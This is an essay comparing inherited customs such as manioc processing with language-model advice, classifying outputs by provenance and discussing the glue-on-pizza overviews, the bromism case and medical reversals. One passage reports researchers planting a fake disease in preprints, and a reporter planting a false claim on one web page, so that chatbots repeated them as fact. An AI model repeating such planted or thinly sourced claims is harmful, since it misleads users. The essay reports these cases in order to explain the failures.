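# Established Practice and New Combinations in Language Model Answers: What Each Inherits and Whether Anyone Can Tell Them Apart

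## How customs are filtered and how language models come to repeat them

A large language model is a computer program trained on a vast amount of human writing to produce text in reply to what a person types. ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. People often ask these programs for practical advice, such as how to cook something, how to word a complaint, or what to plant where. Some of the advice repeats what people have done for generations, and some combines pieces of writing that nobody had combined before. Anthropology, statistics and computer science all have some bearing on whether the difference matters and whether anybody can detect it.

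Suppose a gardener asks a language model twice how to keep her tomatoes healthy. One answer is to move the tomatoes to a different bed each year, which is ordinary crop rotation and has been practised by farmers for centuries. The other is to spray the leaves with diluted milk every Sunday and spread coffee grounds around the stems the same evening. Suppose also that both halves of the second answer circulate on gardening sites, but no gardener has ever followed them together on that schedule. Each answer is a couple of calm, helpful sentences with a reason attached, so she can't tell from the wording which one has centuries of harvests behind it.

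Crop rotation has a selection history, which the milk-and-coffee schedule lacks. A selection history is the record of people trying a practice, then copying, altering or dropping it according to how it turned out. Usually the only record is the practice itself in its current form, after the versions that went badly have disappeared.

### The case of bitter manioc

Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology, gives the best-known example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), and the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints the central passages. The example concerns manioc, also called cassava, a starchy root that yields well in poor, dry soil. Bitter varieties contain compounds that release hydrogen cyanide. According to *Tropical Plantains, Tubers, and Roots*, a review of food processing, fresh bitter roots often contain the equivalent of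 100 to 500 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram. The international limit for cassava flour is 10 milligrams per kilogram.

The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon live largely on these roots. *Why “Bitter” Cassava?* (Wilson and Dufour, 2002) reports that they grow mainly the high-cyanide kinds, even though milder ones are available. The women scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate it into fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink and leave the fibre and starch to stand for two more days before baking them. This work takes about a quarter of a woman's day.

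Chemists can now explain why the procedure works. An intact root keeps linamarin, its main toxic compound, apart from linamarase, the enzyme that breaks it down. Pounding or grating ruptures the cells and brings the two together. The breakdown releases cyanide, which can escape as gas, and water carries off some of what remains. *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava* adds that the result depends on the order of the steps and often on the time they take. Boiling, steaming, baking or frying fresh roots usually leaves half of the cyanide or more, probably because heat disables the enzyme, according to the European food-safety assessment *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*. A sensible newcomer would try boiling the root first, and so would probably stop the reaction that helps remove the cyanide.

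The newcomer would not notice the danger while eating, because boiling manioc removes or reduces its bitter taste and prevents the vomiting and diarrhoea of acute poisoning. Over years, the remaining cyanide causes goitre, nerve damage or paralysis of the legs. Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who decides that the procedure she inherited is meant to remove the bitterness, and drops the steps that don't affect the taste. The food is still not bitter, and she has more time for her children. Years or decades later the family falls ill, with nothing to connect the illness to a change made so long ago. She could not have learned of the danger from her neighbours either, because the full procedure works and she would rarely, if ever, have seen a case of poisoning. Henrich calls such a procedure causally opaque, meaning that a person who carries it out cannot readily infer what each step does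 or how much it matters.

That mother is hypothetical, but Henrich also gives a historical case, which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes. At the start of the seventeenth century, the Portuguese took manioc from South America to West Africa, but not the methods for processing it. The crop spread fast. Centuries later, chronic cyanide poisoning remains a serious health problem in Africa. Some groups there have developed effective processing methods, but these are spreading slowly.

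Outbreaks of konzo, an irreversible paralysis of the legs, complicate this comparison because hunger as well as a missing tradition produced them. Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, explain that the disease strikes people who have lived for weeks on badly processed cassava and little protein. They count 6,788 published cases up to 2009 and think the true number is far higher. People in the affected areas already had established processing methods, they report, but took short cuts because drought or crop failure had left them hungry or because they were selling the crop. Konzo also arrives suddenly, so some of the harm from cassava is easier to notice than Henrich's account suggests. Other harm is harder to notice. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* describes lower cognitive performance among children in konzo areas who have no paralysis, and no cook could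 be expected to trace that to how she processed the cassava.

### What does the filtering

If the cooks did not work out the chemistry, some other process must have preserved the good procedures and eliminated the bad ones. Henrich's answer is that people copy selectively, imitating the healthier, more successful and more respected members of their community. Over the years, a household that skipped the two days of standing would have fewer members whom others wanted to imitate, so its version of the recipe would become less common, even if nobody intended or noticed this.

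*Machine Culture*, which Henrich wrote with Brinkmann, Baumann and others, breaks cultural evolution into variation, transmission and selection. In the manioc case, variation is the differences between cooks' procedures, transmission is a daughter learning from her mother, and selection is some versions gaining followers while others lose them. None of these requires understanding, though a cook who understood the root might produce better variants.

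The filter is coarse because imitators cannot tell which of a successful person's habits caused the success. Henrich's example is a basketball star, whose skill may come from off-season practice, his sleep schedule, a prayer or a taste for carrots, so an admirer copies them all. The filter also acts on conduct rather than explanations, so a sound custom can come with a nonsensical explanation. According to Slate Star Codex, pregnant women in Fiji avoid eating certain sharks, which do contain chemicals that can cause birth defects. When anthropologists pressed them for a reason, the women eventually settled on the idea that their babies would be born with shark skin. They had inherited the taboo from earlier generations, but they seem to have made up the explanation on the spot.

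Laboratory experiments give some support to the claim that practices can improve without anyone understanding why they work. Psychologists have set up chains of participants in which each "generation" passes on a paper aeroplane, a basket or a solution to a hard problem, and performance can improve along the chain even when nobody has an accurate idea why. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, selective copying of successful solutions is enough. But *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* cites two studies with the same set-up, one of which found understanding unnecessary while the other found that it sped up improvement. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* also objects that the participants in one much-cited series, who had to improve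 a wheel with unintuitive behaviour, were literate people with some schooling in physics who did form ideas about how the wheel worked. These experiments show that improvement without understanding can happen, but they are weak evidence about how often it happened in Amazonian kitchens.

The manioc case has critics. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Olivier Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, asked Darna Dufour, who did most of the primary research on Tukanoan manioc, whether the final days of standing change the flavour. They do, because the delay ferments the dough and gives a sourer, more bread-like loaf, which the Tukanoans prefer. The delay adds time but hardly any effort for the cook. The laborious early steps have immediate benefits, since they reduce bitterness and prevent vomiting. On this account, a Tukanoan woman has good reasons of her own for every stage,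 so blind faith is hardly needed to explain why she follows them. Mercier and Morin concede that the preference could have grown out of the habit, and they propose testing this by having people from other cultures taste the bread.

Their objection is about why people copy, and it doesn't refute the history of selection. Many cooks over many generations kept the version with the two-day wait, whether out of respect for their grandmothers or because they liked sour bread. But the objection does affect what they were selecting for. If the Tukanoans kept the wait mainly for the taste, they were selecting for flavour and got safety along with it.

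### How a language model is trained and how it answers

Customs like this reach a language model only where somebody has written about them. In the first and longest stage of training, the developers run a huge collection of text (the training corpus) through the model, which has to predict each next word from the words before it. Strictly the unit is a token, a word or a fragment of one. The model assigns a probability to a whole passage by multiplying these predictions together:

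p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here p(w₂ | w₁) means the probability of the second token given the first. Training adjusts the model's weights, the many billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the text of the corpus as probable as possible. Statisticians call this fitting by maximum likelihood. After each misprediction, training passes a small correction back through the layers of the network, and after an enormous number of corrections the weights hold a compressed statistical summary of the corpus.

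If a thousand pages about grated manioc have "days" after the words "let it stand for two", and one page has "hours", the model will give "days" nearly all of the probability. That probability reflects how often people wrote each word, so a family that stayed well because it waited affects it only if somebody wrote about the family or the custom it was following.

To answer a question, the model treats it as the opening of a text and continues that text one token at a time, drawing each token from its predictions. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, describes prompting as conditioning, meaning that the reply is a sample from the model's estimate of what text would follow the prompt. Few prompts match anything in the corpus exactly, so the model has to treat different-looking contexts as similar and pool what it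 has learned from them. Shalizi calls this smoothing, and it lets a model respond sensibly to a question it has never encountered. The model uses the same smoothing to handle a rephrased question and to answer one that nobody has written about, and its answer is fluent in both cases.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Tens of thousands of paid workers rate the model's outputs, and developers adjust its weights to make the kinds of answers the raters preferred more likely. This training explains much of the even, obliging tone of both replies to the gardener. A rater can judge whether an answer is clear and seems right to her, but she does not test the advice by growing the tomatoes.

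An answer of this kind comes from the weights alone, so the model has no source page to check. Many chatbots can also search the web first. The software places text from the pages it finds in the prompt, and the model continues from the question and that text together. A reader has only the answer itself unless there was a search, in which case she can follow the links and compare. Even then, a sentence next to a link may come more from the weights than from the page.

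### Models as cultural technology

Because so much of this machinery consists of other people's writing, Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025) that large models belong with writing, print, libraries and internet search, which all let people use what others have found out. They think the usual picture of a chatbot as an artificial mind is a mistake. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's drafts.

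They also compare models to markets and bureaucracies, because a model does more than look things up. A price condenses what countless buyers and sellers know into one number, which is useful though it loses most of the detail. A model likewise condenses a corpus and can then rearrange it, turning ornate prose into plain or one genre into another. Condensing favours common cases, so models tend to be most accurate in situations that their training data covers often and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones. Farrell and Shalizi return to this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*, where they note that a model's answer may not show when the situation is rare or new, which is the same difficulty the gardener has.

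Shalizi (2026) has since put the claim more sharply in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, slides for a March 2026 workshop. He argues that generative AI retrieves and synthesises information by formula, having learned the templates, tropes and genre conventions that recur in text. Human culture is formulaic too, from oral epic to the layout of a scientific paper, and Shalizi sees nothing wrong with that. Because formulas are traditional, he concludes that generative AI is "mechanized/prosthetic tradition". He borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun between intelligence, which belongs to a living person and dies with that person, and intellect, which is intelligence that a community has stored in habits, symbols and rules. Barzun's example is the alphabet, which millions of people learn though they could never have invented it. In Shalizi's view, models supply intellect but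 have no intelligence.

The fuller text of the slides, reposted in *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (DeLong, 2026), contains two qualifications. The first is that models do more than repeat, since they produce things they could never have memorised. The second is that they give access only to the part of tradition that people have put online, and perhaps only to its outward forms. That mostly excludes unwritten languages, secretive crafts and, one might add, whatever a Tukanoan girl learns from the feel of the pulp.

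This argument depends mostly on the step from formula to tradition, but "formula" covers two different things. The two days of standing are a formula whose content people have tried. The layout of a recipe, with its numbered steps and confident imperatives, is also a formula, but it can hold any content. Farrell himself, in Programmable Mutter's *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung*, likens models to storytelling traditions, which are shared stocks of generic material from which a teller makes a particular tale. The tale can be entirely new even if the teller has taken every phrase from that stock.

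An opposing view to Shalizi's is that models also work out things that no source contains. Brinkmann and colleagues give this view some support. They point to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program rather than a language model, which began without any human games and arrived at better strategies than those of its makers. They also conjecture that machines with very broad knowledge may come up with combinations that humans would not find.

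## What makes an output a restatement or something new

The gardener's two answers were easy to sort because the example specified where each one came from. Real answers don't come with that information, and most fall somewhere between established advice like crop rotation and an untried idea like the milk-and-coffee schedule. Five categories cover most of them.

A restated consensus, such as the crop-rotation answer, is an output whose claim or advice appears in many independent sources in the training text and that people follow in practice. A thinly attested claim also appears in the training text, but only in one source or a few copies of it. For example, suppose a forum user recommended storing onions in a violin case and two websites copied the post. A model that repeats the tip didn't invent it, but the tip still comes from only one person.

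A recombination joins elements that appear separately in the training text but not in that combination, as in the milk-and-coffee schedule. An extrapolation applies a known rule or practice outside the conditions in which people have tried it. A model extrapolates if it gives a gardener in the Kenyan highlands the sowing dates that growers worked out in Ohio. A confabulation, which many writers call a "hallucination", is a specific claim that neither a source nor a sound inference supports. A model confabulates if it backs up the milk spray with a 1994 Dutch field trial that never took place.

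These labels describe where a claim came from, not whether it is true, since a consensus can be wrong and a recombination can work very well. The labels apply to single claims rather than whole replies, because a model can restate established advice on crop rotation in one sentence and make up a Dutch field trial in the next.

### Wording, claim, combination, situation

An answer can be new in some respects and not in others, and its wording matters least. "Shift your tomatoes onto fresh ground each spring" may be a sentence that nobody has written before, but the advice is ordinary crop rotation. Software can measure how many runs of words an output shares with the training text, but little overlap doesn't show that the advice is new. If an answer included the claim that tomatoes do best after three years of leeks, and no source contained it, the claim would be new even if it were worded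 in stock phrases.

A combination can be new even when every part of it is old. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, gives the example of Sweden, where until 1967 people drove on the left, mostly in imported cars with the steering wheel also on the left. Each arrangement was ordinary somewhere, but together they gave drivers a poor view when overtaking. Jansson thinks this mismatch may have helped push the country to switch to driving on the right.

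An answer can contain nothing new and still be applied to a new situation. Suppose the gardener grows her tomatoes in pots on a balcony and refills them with fresh compost every year. Farmers rotate crops largely because a crop's pests and diseases build up in the soil where it grew. She throws that soil away, so the advice to rotate does very little for her, even though centuries of harvests support it. Searching the training text would not reveal the problem, because the advice is correct for the farms it was written about.

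### In print, widely held, and tried

A claim that a model learned from the internet may not be widely believed, and even a widely believed claim may never have been tried, though people easily assume otherwise in both cases. A practice can also be thoroughly tried without ever appearing on the internet.

| Advice or practice | In the training text? | Widely and independently held? | Tried in practice? |
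|---|---|---|---|
| Move tomatoes to another bed each year | Yes | Yes | Yes, for centuries |
| Read the full terms and conditions before you agree | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Read the local swell before leaving one village's harbour | Hardly | Yes, in the village | Yes, daily |
| Store onions in a violin case | Yes | No, one post and two copies | Perhaps once |
| Spray milk and spread coffee grounds every Sunday | Only the halves | No | Not together |
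| Follow a remedy from a trial that never took place | No | No | No |

The advice about terms and conditions is common in print, and many sensible people recommend it for different reasons, but so few follow it that it has had little chance to fail or improve. A model that repeats it is restating a consensus among writers, which doesn't meet the definition above because the practice is missing. The village fishermen's knowledge of the swell has a long selection history, but almost none of it is in print. At best, a model can offer general remarks about swell that happen to agree with what the fishermen know.

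The middle column depends heavily on the word "independently". Suppose a writer is twice as likely to recommend a tip that works as one that doesn't. If ten writers each tried the tip and recommended it without consulting one another, their agreement multiplies the odds that it works by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of them copied the tenth, their agreement only doubles the odds. The ten pages may look much the same in both cases, and training gives a copied sentence as much weight as an original one.

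### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, short answers that a language model writes at the top of the search results. People who searched for how to keep cheese on pizza could be told to mix about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* traced the tip to a comment that one user had posted on the discussion site Reddit eleven years earlier. The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* quotes the comment, whose author promised "a little unique flavor" and said they liked Elmer's school glue.

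The glue answer had a source, though it looked invented. Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the affair, attributes it to sarcastic material on forums. According to the post, the feature works from top search results as well as training data, so outright invention is seldom the cause when it goes wrong. Google explained another answer, which recommended eating rocks, by a lack of serious material on the subject, which it calls a "data void". Practically nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat, and hardly any serious page discussed it, but a satirical article did, and a geological software company had republished that article on its website. Both answers repeated thinly attested claims, each of which came from a single joke.

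Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, reports that in June, people who asked Google how much glue to add to pizza got the same advice again, with a link to a Business Insider article about the original blunder. 9to5Google described the same loop, and BGR noted that pages discussing the right amount of glue, including its own, had multiplied within a few weeks. When Fortune reporters tried similar searches, no overview appeared, so Google may have switched it off by then. Many journalists had now written about glue and pizza, mostly to make fun of it, but no more people were recommending it than before. A page that ridicules a claim still contains it, which is enough to mislead any system that counts mentions.

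Copies can also pass for independent confirmation. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a skin condition called bixonimania. They uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server, a site where researchers post papers before review, Tangermann recounts in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. Chatbots then described the disease as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Three researchers in India later cited the fake studies as genuine in a peer-reviewed journal, which eventually retracted the paper, *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports. Until the retraction, anyone checking the chatbots' claim could have found a reviewed article by people with no connection to the hoax. A hoax may not need even two fake studies. Gizmodo describes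 how the BBC reporter Thomas Germain got ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to recognise him as a champion hot-dog eater by putting one page on his own website.

### New to whom

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished two ways an idea can be new. It is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative, or H-creative, if as far as anyone knows nobody had it before. A child who notices unaided that 1 + 3 = 4, that 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and that adding further odd numbers keeps giving squares has had a P-creative idea, but not an H-creative one, because the pattern has been known for many centuries. Boden also required a creative idea to be surprising and valuable. Only newness matters for sorting outputs, since the milk-and-coffee schedule may be new and worthless.

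The distinction between a restatement and something new fits a language model a little awkwardly, because a model can construct a claim that was already in its training text. It may retain nothing usable from a page that appeared there once, and later put the same claim together from other material. Under the natural reading, an output is new to the model only if neither the training text nor the prompt contained it, so this claim would not count as new. Mathematicians already face this problem with independent rediscovery, when a result that a model worked out turns up in an old paper.

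Practical advice that is new in history cannot have a record of trial anywhere. Advice that is new only to the model may have such a record, but the record could not have influenced the model's answer. Suppose a chatbot worked out the fishermen's rule about the swell from general oceanography. Generations of fishermen would have tested the rule, but their experience would have played no part in the chatbot's answer. A visitor who followed the answer would be safe, though neither she nor the chatbot would have had the fishermen's reason for thinking so.

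### Paraphrases, averages and sums

A paraphrase counts as a restatement only if the new wording keeps the old claim. A hurried reader would accept "leave the pulp overnight or longer" as a version of "let the pulp stand for two days", but the new wording permits a single night. When a custom's safety depends on a detail that nobody understands, as with manioc, a loose paraphrase can produce an untried variant.

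An average of conflicting recommendations is harder to classify. When sources disagree about a quantity, a model may recommend a figure in the middle that none of them gives. If the sources were estimating the same thing, such as the weight of a pumpkin from a photograph, the middle figure is probably better than most of their estimates. But if they were describing alternative arrangements, it can be worse than any of them. For example, some countries drive on the left and others on the right, and driving in the middle would be more dangerous than either. Both kinds of average are recombinations, and both can be mistaken for consensus because they fall between figures from credible sources. A model that samples its next word from its predictions will often pick one side, so the risk of a bad average is greater when someone asks it to reconcile the sources.

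An output can be new without being any less trustworthy. The product of two long numbers may appear nowhere in the training text, but it doesn't need to have been tested by generations of people, because anyone can check the steps. A valid deduction can also be new and checkable, and its conclusion is as reliable as its premises. Practical deductions, though, tend to rely on an unstated premise. A cook who wants twice as much cake can double the flour by arithmetic. If she also doubles the baking time, she is assuming that time scales with quantity, and she will probably burn the cake.

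The definition of confabulation also, oddly, covers arithmetic errors. When a model multiplies incorrectly, its answer is a specific claim that no source supports and no sound inference yields, so it counts as confabulation, like the invented Dutch trial. That seems right as a guide to how far to trust the answer, though the two errors arise in different ways.

Applying a custom in a new place is the standard case of extrapolation, and how large the extrapolation is depends on what makes the custom work. Farmers in Ohio choose sowing dates to avoid frost. In the Kenyan highlands, close to the equator, the timing of the rains matters more, so Ohio's dates may be useless there even if the soil and the beans are identical. Applying a treatment to a different group of patients raises the same difficulty, and the best-known recent case of a person harmed after taking a chatbot's advice may be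 an example.

### The man who replaced his salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man in Seattle who went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history, and at first he told the staff that he took no medicines or supplements. His blood test showed far too much chloride, but the balance of charged particles in his blood did not fit a high chloride level. He was very thirsty but afraid of the water the staff offered him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape. The doctors held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic.

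After consulting poison control, the doctors suspected bromide, a chemical relative of chloride that registers as chloride on the standard test. A dedicated test later measured 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre of blood, more than 230 times the upper end of the normal range. Bromide poisoning, or bromism, can cause paranoia and hallucinations. The man was given fluids and recovered over three weeks in hospital, and he was still well without medication two weeks after he left.

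As he improved, he explained what he had done. He had read about the harm that table salt (sodium chloride) does, and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself by eliminating chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, where he read that bromide can replace chloride, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

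The poisoning and its cause are about as certain as a single case allows, but Eichenberger and colleagues never had access to the chat log, and they write that nobody will ever know exactly what answer the man got from ChatGPT. They inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0, and they thought the swap he read about was probably meant for some other purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what chloride can be replaced with, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

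Their test shows that the program could mention bromide in answer to a vague question, but not that it recommended eating it. The question, as they report it, did not mention food. In a reporter's test, described in *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, the program listed bromide only under cleaning and disinfecting, with a note about hot tubs. Some retellings leave out this uncertainty. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* says the chatbot "suggested" that the man swap one salt for the other, and describes the doctors' question as one about diet. Popular Science's *Man develops psychosis following ChatGPT’s salt-free diet* is more careful and allows that he may have misread an answer about something else.

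So whether the output was a restatement or something new depends on a conversation that nobody can recover. If ChatGPT told the man that bromide can replace chloride in a hot tub, it restated an ordinary fact about disinfectants, and he was the one who extended it to food. If it recommended sodium bromide as a seasoning, it presumably recombined two facts from school chemistry, that bromide resembles chloride and that table salt is sodium chloride, into the conclusion that sodium bromide can replace table salt. Doctors were warning against that inference long ago. In *Sodium versus Potassium Salts*, from 1890, a Dr Laborde protests against treating chemically related salts as interchangeable, since bromides and chlorides act so differently on the body.

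The guess leaves out that doctors had already put sodium bromide in people's food. *Bromide of Sodium*, a note from 1871, reports that Meredith Clymer, a New York physician who treated epilepsy with it, found that it tasted "very like common salt" and could replace salt in bread, butter, eggs or milk. *Salt-Starvation in Epilepsy* (1901) describes a trial in which 28 patients ate as little chloride as possible and got bread baked with three grams of sodium bromide per loaf. They ate about three grams of the bromide a day without knowing it. Their seizures reportedly became rarer and milder, and none of them developed bromism. The anonymous commentator was not wholly persuaded and wanted someone to test the low-chloride diet and the bromide separately.

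The swap therefore has a selection history, which ended in its rejection. By 1886 the New York physician Dana, in *Epilepsy*, feared that the "reign of bromides" had left patients worse off, with weakened bodies and dulled minds. Manufacturers nevertheless sold bromides for insomnia, hysteria and anxiety, and *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* notes that in the early twentieth century up to 8 per cent of psychiatric admissions had raised bromide levels. American regulators removed bromide from medicines between 1975 and 1989. A "yes" in the last column of the table is therefore not enough by itself, because a practice may have been tried at length and then dropped for good reason. A model or reader that found only the page from 1901 would have evidence of the swap's early promise but not of its later rejection.

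The old doctors also understood that bromide is more dangerous on a low-salt diet, which the man could not have seen. According to *The Treatment of Epilepsy*, written when salt-free diets were still fairly new, the aim was to replace a third of the chloride in the blood with bromide, and anything beyond that poisoned the patient. A patient who ate less chloride reached that limit sooner, so *Salt Starvation in the Bromide Treatment of Epilepsy* (1902) recommends halving the dose of bromide for anyone on a low-salt diet. The man in Seattle was cutting out as much chloride as he could while adding bromide at every meal, with no doctor to measure either.

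Extrapolation seems the best label for the dietary swap, whoever made it. It applied a practice that doctors had tried on epileptic patients, at measured doses and under observation, to a healthy man with no limit on the dose. If the log turned up, it would show what ChatGPT wrote, but not whether the program had drawn on those old journals, on chemistry textbooks or on advice about hot tubs.

### Degrees of newness

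No sharp line separates the five categories. A claim with one source is thinly attested and a claim with a thousand independent sources is consensus, but no particular number of sources marks the change. Whether an output counts as a recombination depends on how finely one divides the material. An anthropologist would see the Tukanoan procedure as one practice, while a chemist would see a combination of a dozen steps. Jansson similarly argues that the size of a cultural unit depends on how closely one looks, and that every unit contains smaller ones.

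Work on image generators suggests that the line between restatement and novelty is blurred in the outputs as well as in the definitions. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) sorts generated pictures by their distance from the training set and from each other. A picture very close to one in the training set counts as memorised. One that is far from the training set but close to other generated pictures counts as spurious, because the model repeatedly produces something that wasn't in its training data. A picture far from both counts as generalised. As the training set grows, memorised pictures become rarer and generalised ones more common, while spurious ones increase and then decline in between. The three groups coexist over part of that range, and the borders between them depend on cut-offs, at least one of which Pham chose by eye.

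Distance from the training set is still a poor guide to whether an answer can be trusted, because a small change in a text can matter a great deal to whoever acts on it. The gardener could move her milk spray from Sunday to Monday and produce a schedule that nobody has ever written down, without affecting her tomatoes. Replacing "chloride" with "bromide" in a sentence about seasoning changes only one word, but could poison someone who follows it. It matters more how many people had independent grounds for the claim, how long they tried the practice and whether they kept it, and how much the new case differs in whatever made the practice work. With a combination, it also matters whether one part changes the effect of another, as the missing salt did with the bromide. These considerations can conflict for the same piece of advice. The bromide diet had several doctors and decades of use behind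 it, but even if those doctors were all right about epilepsy, it would still have been a bad idea for the man in Seattle.

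## Does repeating an established practice pass on its filtering?

Crop rotation seems safe to act on because farmers have used it for so many harvests. But the gardener got the advice from a program trained on what people have written about farming, and it isn't obvious how much of the farmers' experience that advice reflects.

The argument that repeating an established practice passes on some of its filtering combines two claims, usually made by different writers. The first is that customs that help people tend to last, even when nobody can say how they help. The blog The Scholar's Stage draws on Henrich and the political scientist James C. Scott to defend inherited custom in this way. The second is that AI learns as traditions do. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of irrational intelligence*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Trask argues that AI only began to work once it "started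 learning like a tradition". Shalizi's phrase about mechanised tradition makes a similar comparison, but it describes the technology without giving any particular reason to trust it.

None of them sets the argument out in full. Put together, it would run like this:

1. The practice lasted because it worked.
2. The training text records it accurately.
3. The model repeats what the text records.
4. The user's situation resembles the one in which the practice was filtered.

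So the model's answer deserves some of the trust owed to the practice.

Trask would probably want an argument with fewer premises, because he thinks training is itself a kind of filtering. A belief stays in the weights, he writes, only as long as it lowers the loss (the measure of the model's prediction errors), much as ritual hand-washing lasted because the people who did it tended to fare better. But the two filters test for different things. Hand-washing had to keep people alive, while a sentence about it only has to help predict what somebody wrote, and a page that recommends a useless charm trains the model just as well. Trask's best example is AlphaGo's surprising 37th move in a 2016 match, but AlphaGo learned by playing games of Go to the end, so a bad habit could make it lose. A language model learning to predict a page about growing tomatoes gets no such feedback on whether the page's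 advice works. For ordinary customs, then, the argument needs all four premises.

### What survival shows

Suppose a region starts out with 1,000 customs that help the people who follow them and 1,000 that harm them. In each generation, a helpful custom has a 95 per cent chance of surviving and a harmful one has an 85 per cent chance. After 20 generations, or roughly five centuries, about 358 helpful customs remain and only 39 harmful ones. The probability that a surviving custom is helpful has risen from 0.50 to about 0.90, and nobody had to understand anything. In general,

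odds that a surviving custom is helpful = starting odds × (h ÷ k)ⁿ

where h is the chance that a helpful custom survives one generation, k is the same chance for a harmful one, and n is the number of generations.

If the harm is slow or hard to see, people might drop harmful customs only slightly more readily than helpful ones, with 94 per cent of the harmful ones surviving each generation. After the same five centuries, 290 harmful customs would remain beside the 358 helpful ones, and the probability that a surviving custom is helpful would be only about 0.55. Reaching 0.90 would take roughly another 188 generations. The starting odds also matter. If only one custom in ten had been helpful at the start, even the sharper filter would leave that probability at about 0.5.

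Age alone is therefore weak evidence. How much faster people abandon the bad version than the good one matters more, and that depends on whether they can see that it is bad. A farmer who sows too early loses the seedlings within weeks, whereas the cyanide in badly prepared manioc can take years to cause harm. A charm over the door does no harm, so it may last as long as a custom that helps. The Scholar's Stage largely concedes this, saying that some inherited customs are probably accumulated accidents, the cultural counterpart of genetic drift, and that it has no way to tell them from the useful ones.

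The filter can even run backwards, as Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, show with a mathematical model of folk remedies. In their simplest case people fall ill once, and a remedy spreads only while a sick person is using it in front of others. The average number of people who take it up from one user then comes to

converts = c ÷ (r + a + d)

where c is the rate at which a sick user wins converts, and r, a and d are the rates at which users recover, abandon the remedy or die. A good remedy raises r, because its users get well and stop demonstrating it. It also lowers a, because fewer of them give up on it. If people seldom give up on remedies anyway, perhaps because custom discourages it, the first effect is larger than the second, and a useless or harmful remedy spreads better than a good one. In the invented region, this would be like giving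 harmful customs a 96 per cent chance of surviving each generation. After 20 generations a survivor would be more likely harmful than helpful, and a long history would count slightly against it.

Tanaka and colleagues also found that good remedies do better when people keep using them in public after recovering, or when the illness returns and each bout gives another chance to demonstrate the cure. They assume that onlookers copy without regard to results, whereas Henrich assumes that people imitate the healthy and successful. They defend their assumption by noting that an onlooker judging a remedy would need to know a lot, such as whether the other person had the same complaint and would have recovered anyway. This defence seems to hold for a cough but not for a field of rice, where everyone can see the yield. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* treats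 medicine as an anomaly for much the same reason, since what people learn from their culture in other areas is generally reliable.

### Standard treatments on trial

Medicine is also the field where researchers have most thoroughly tested practices that were already standard. *A decade of reversal* (2013) covers every original article that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 2,044 articles, 363 tested an established practice. Of those, 146 (40.2 per cent) were reversals, meaning that the practice proved no better than a lesser therapy. Another 138 (38.0 per cent) reaffirmed the practice, and the remaining 79 were inconclusive.

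In a larger search, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) found a lower rate of reversal. They examined 3,017 randomised trials, of which 1,644 tested an established practice. They found 415 apparent reversals and dropped 19 that systematic reviews contradicted, leaving 396, or about 24 per cent of the 1,644. They grouped positive and inconclusive results together, so their count doesn't show what share of practices were reaffirmed. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reported an even lower rate in cancer journals, with 64 reversals in 495 trials (13 per cent).

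Researchers mostly test practices that somebody already doubts, and are unlikely to run a trial on whether to set a broken leg. These figures therefore don't mean that between an eighth and two-fifths of medicine is useless. A reversed practice is no better than doing less, but it isn't necessarily harmful. Most of these practices were also young by the standards of the invented region. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if it appeared in guidelines or if they could show that doctors used it outside trials, and a practice might meet either condition within a few years.

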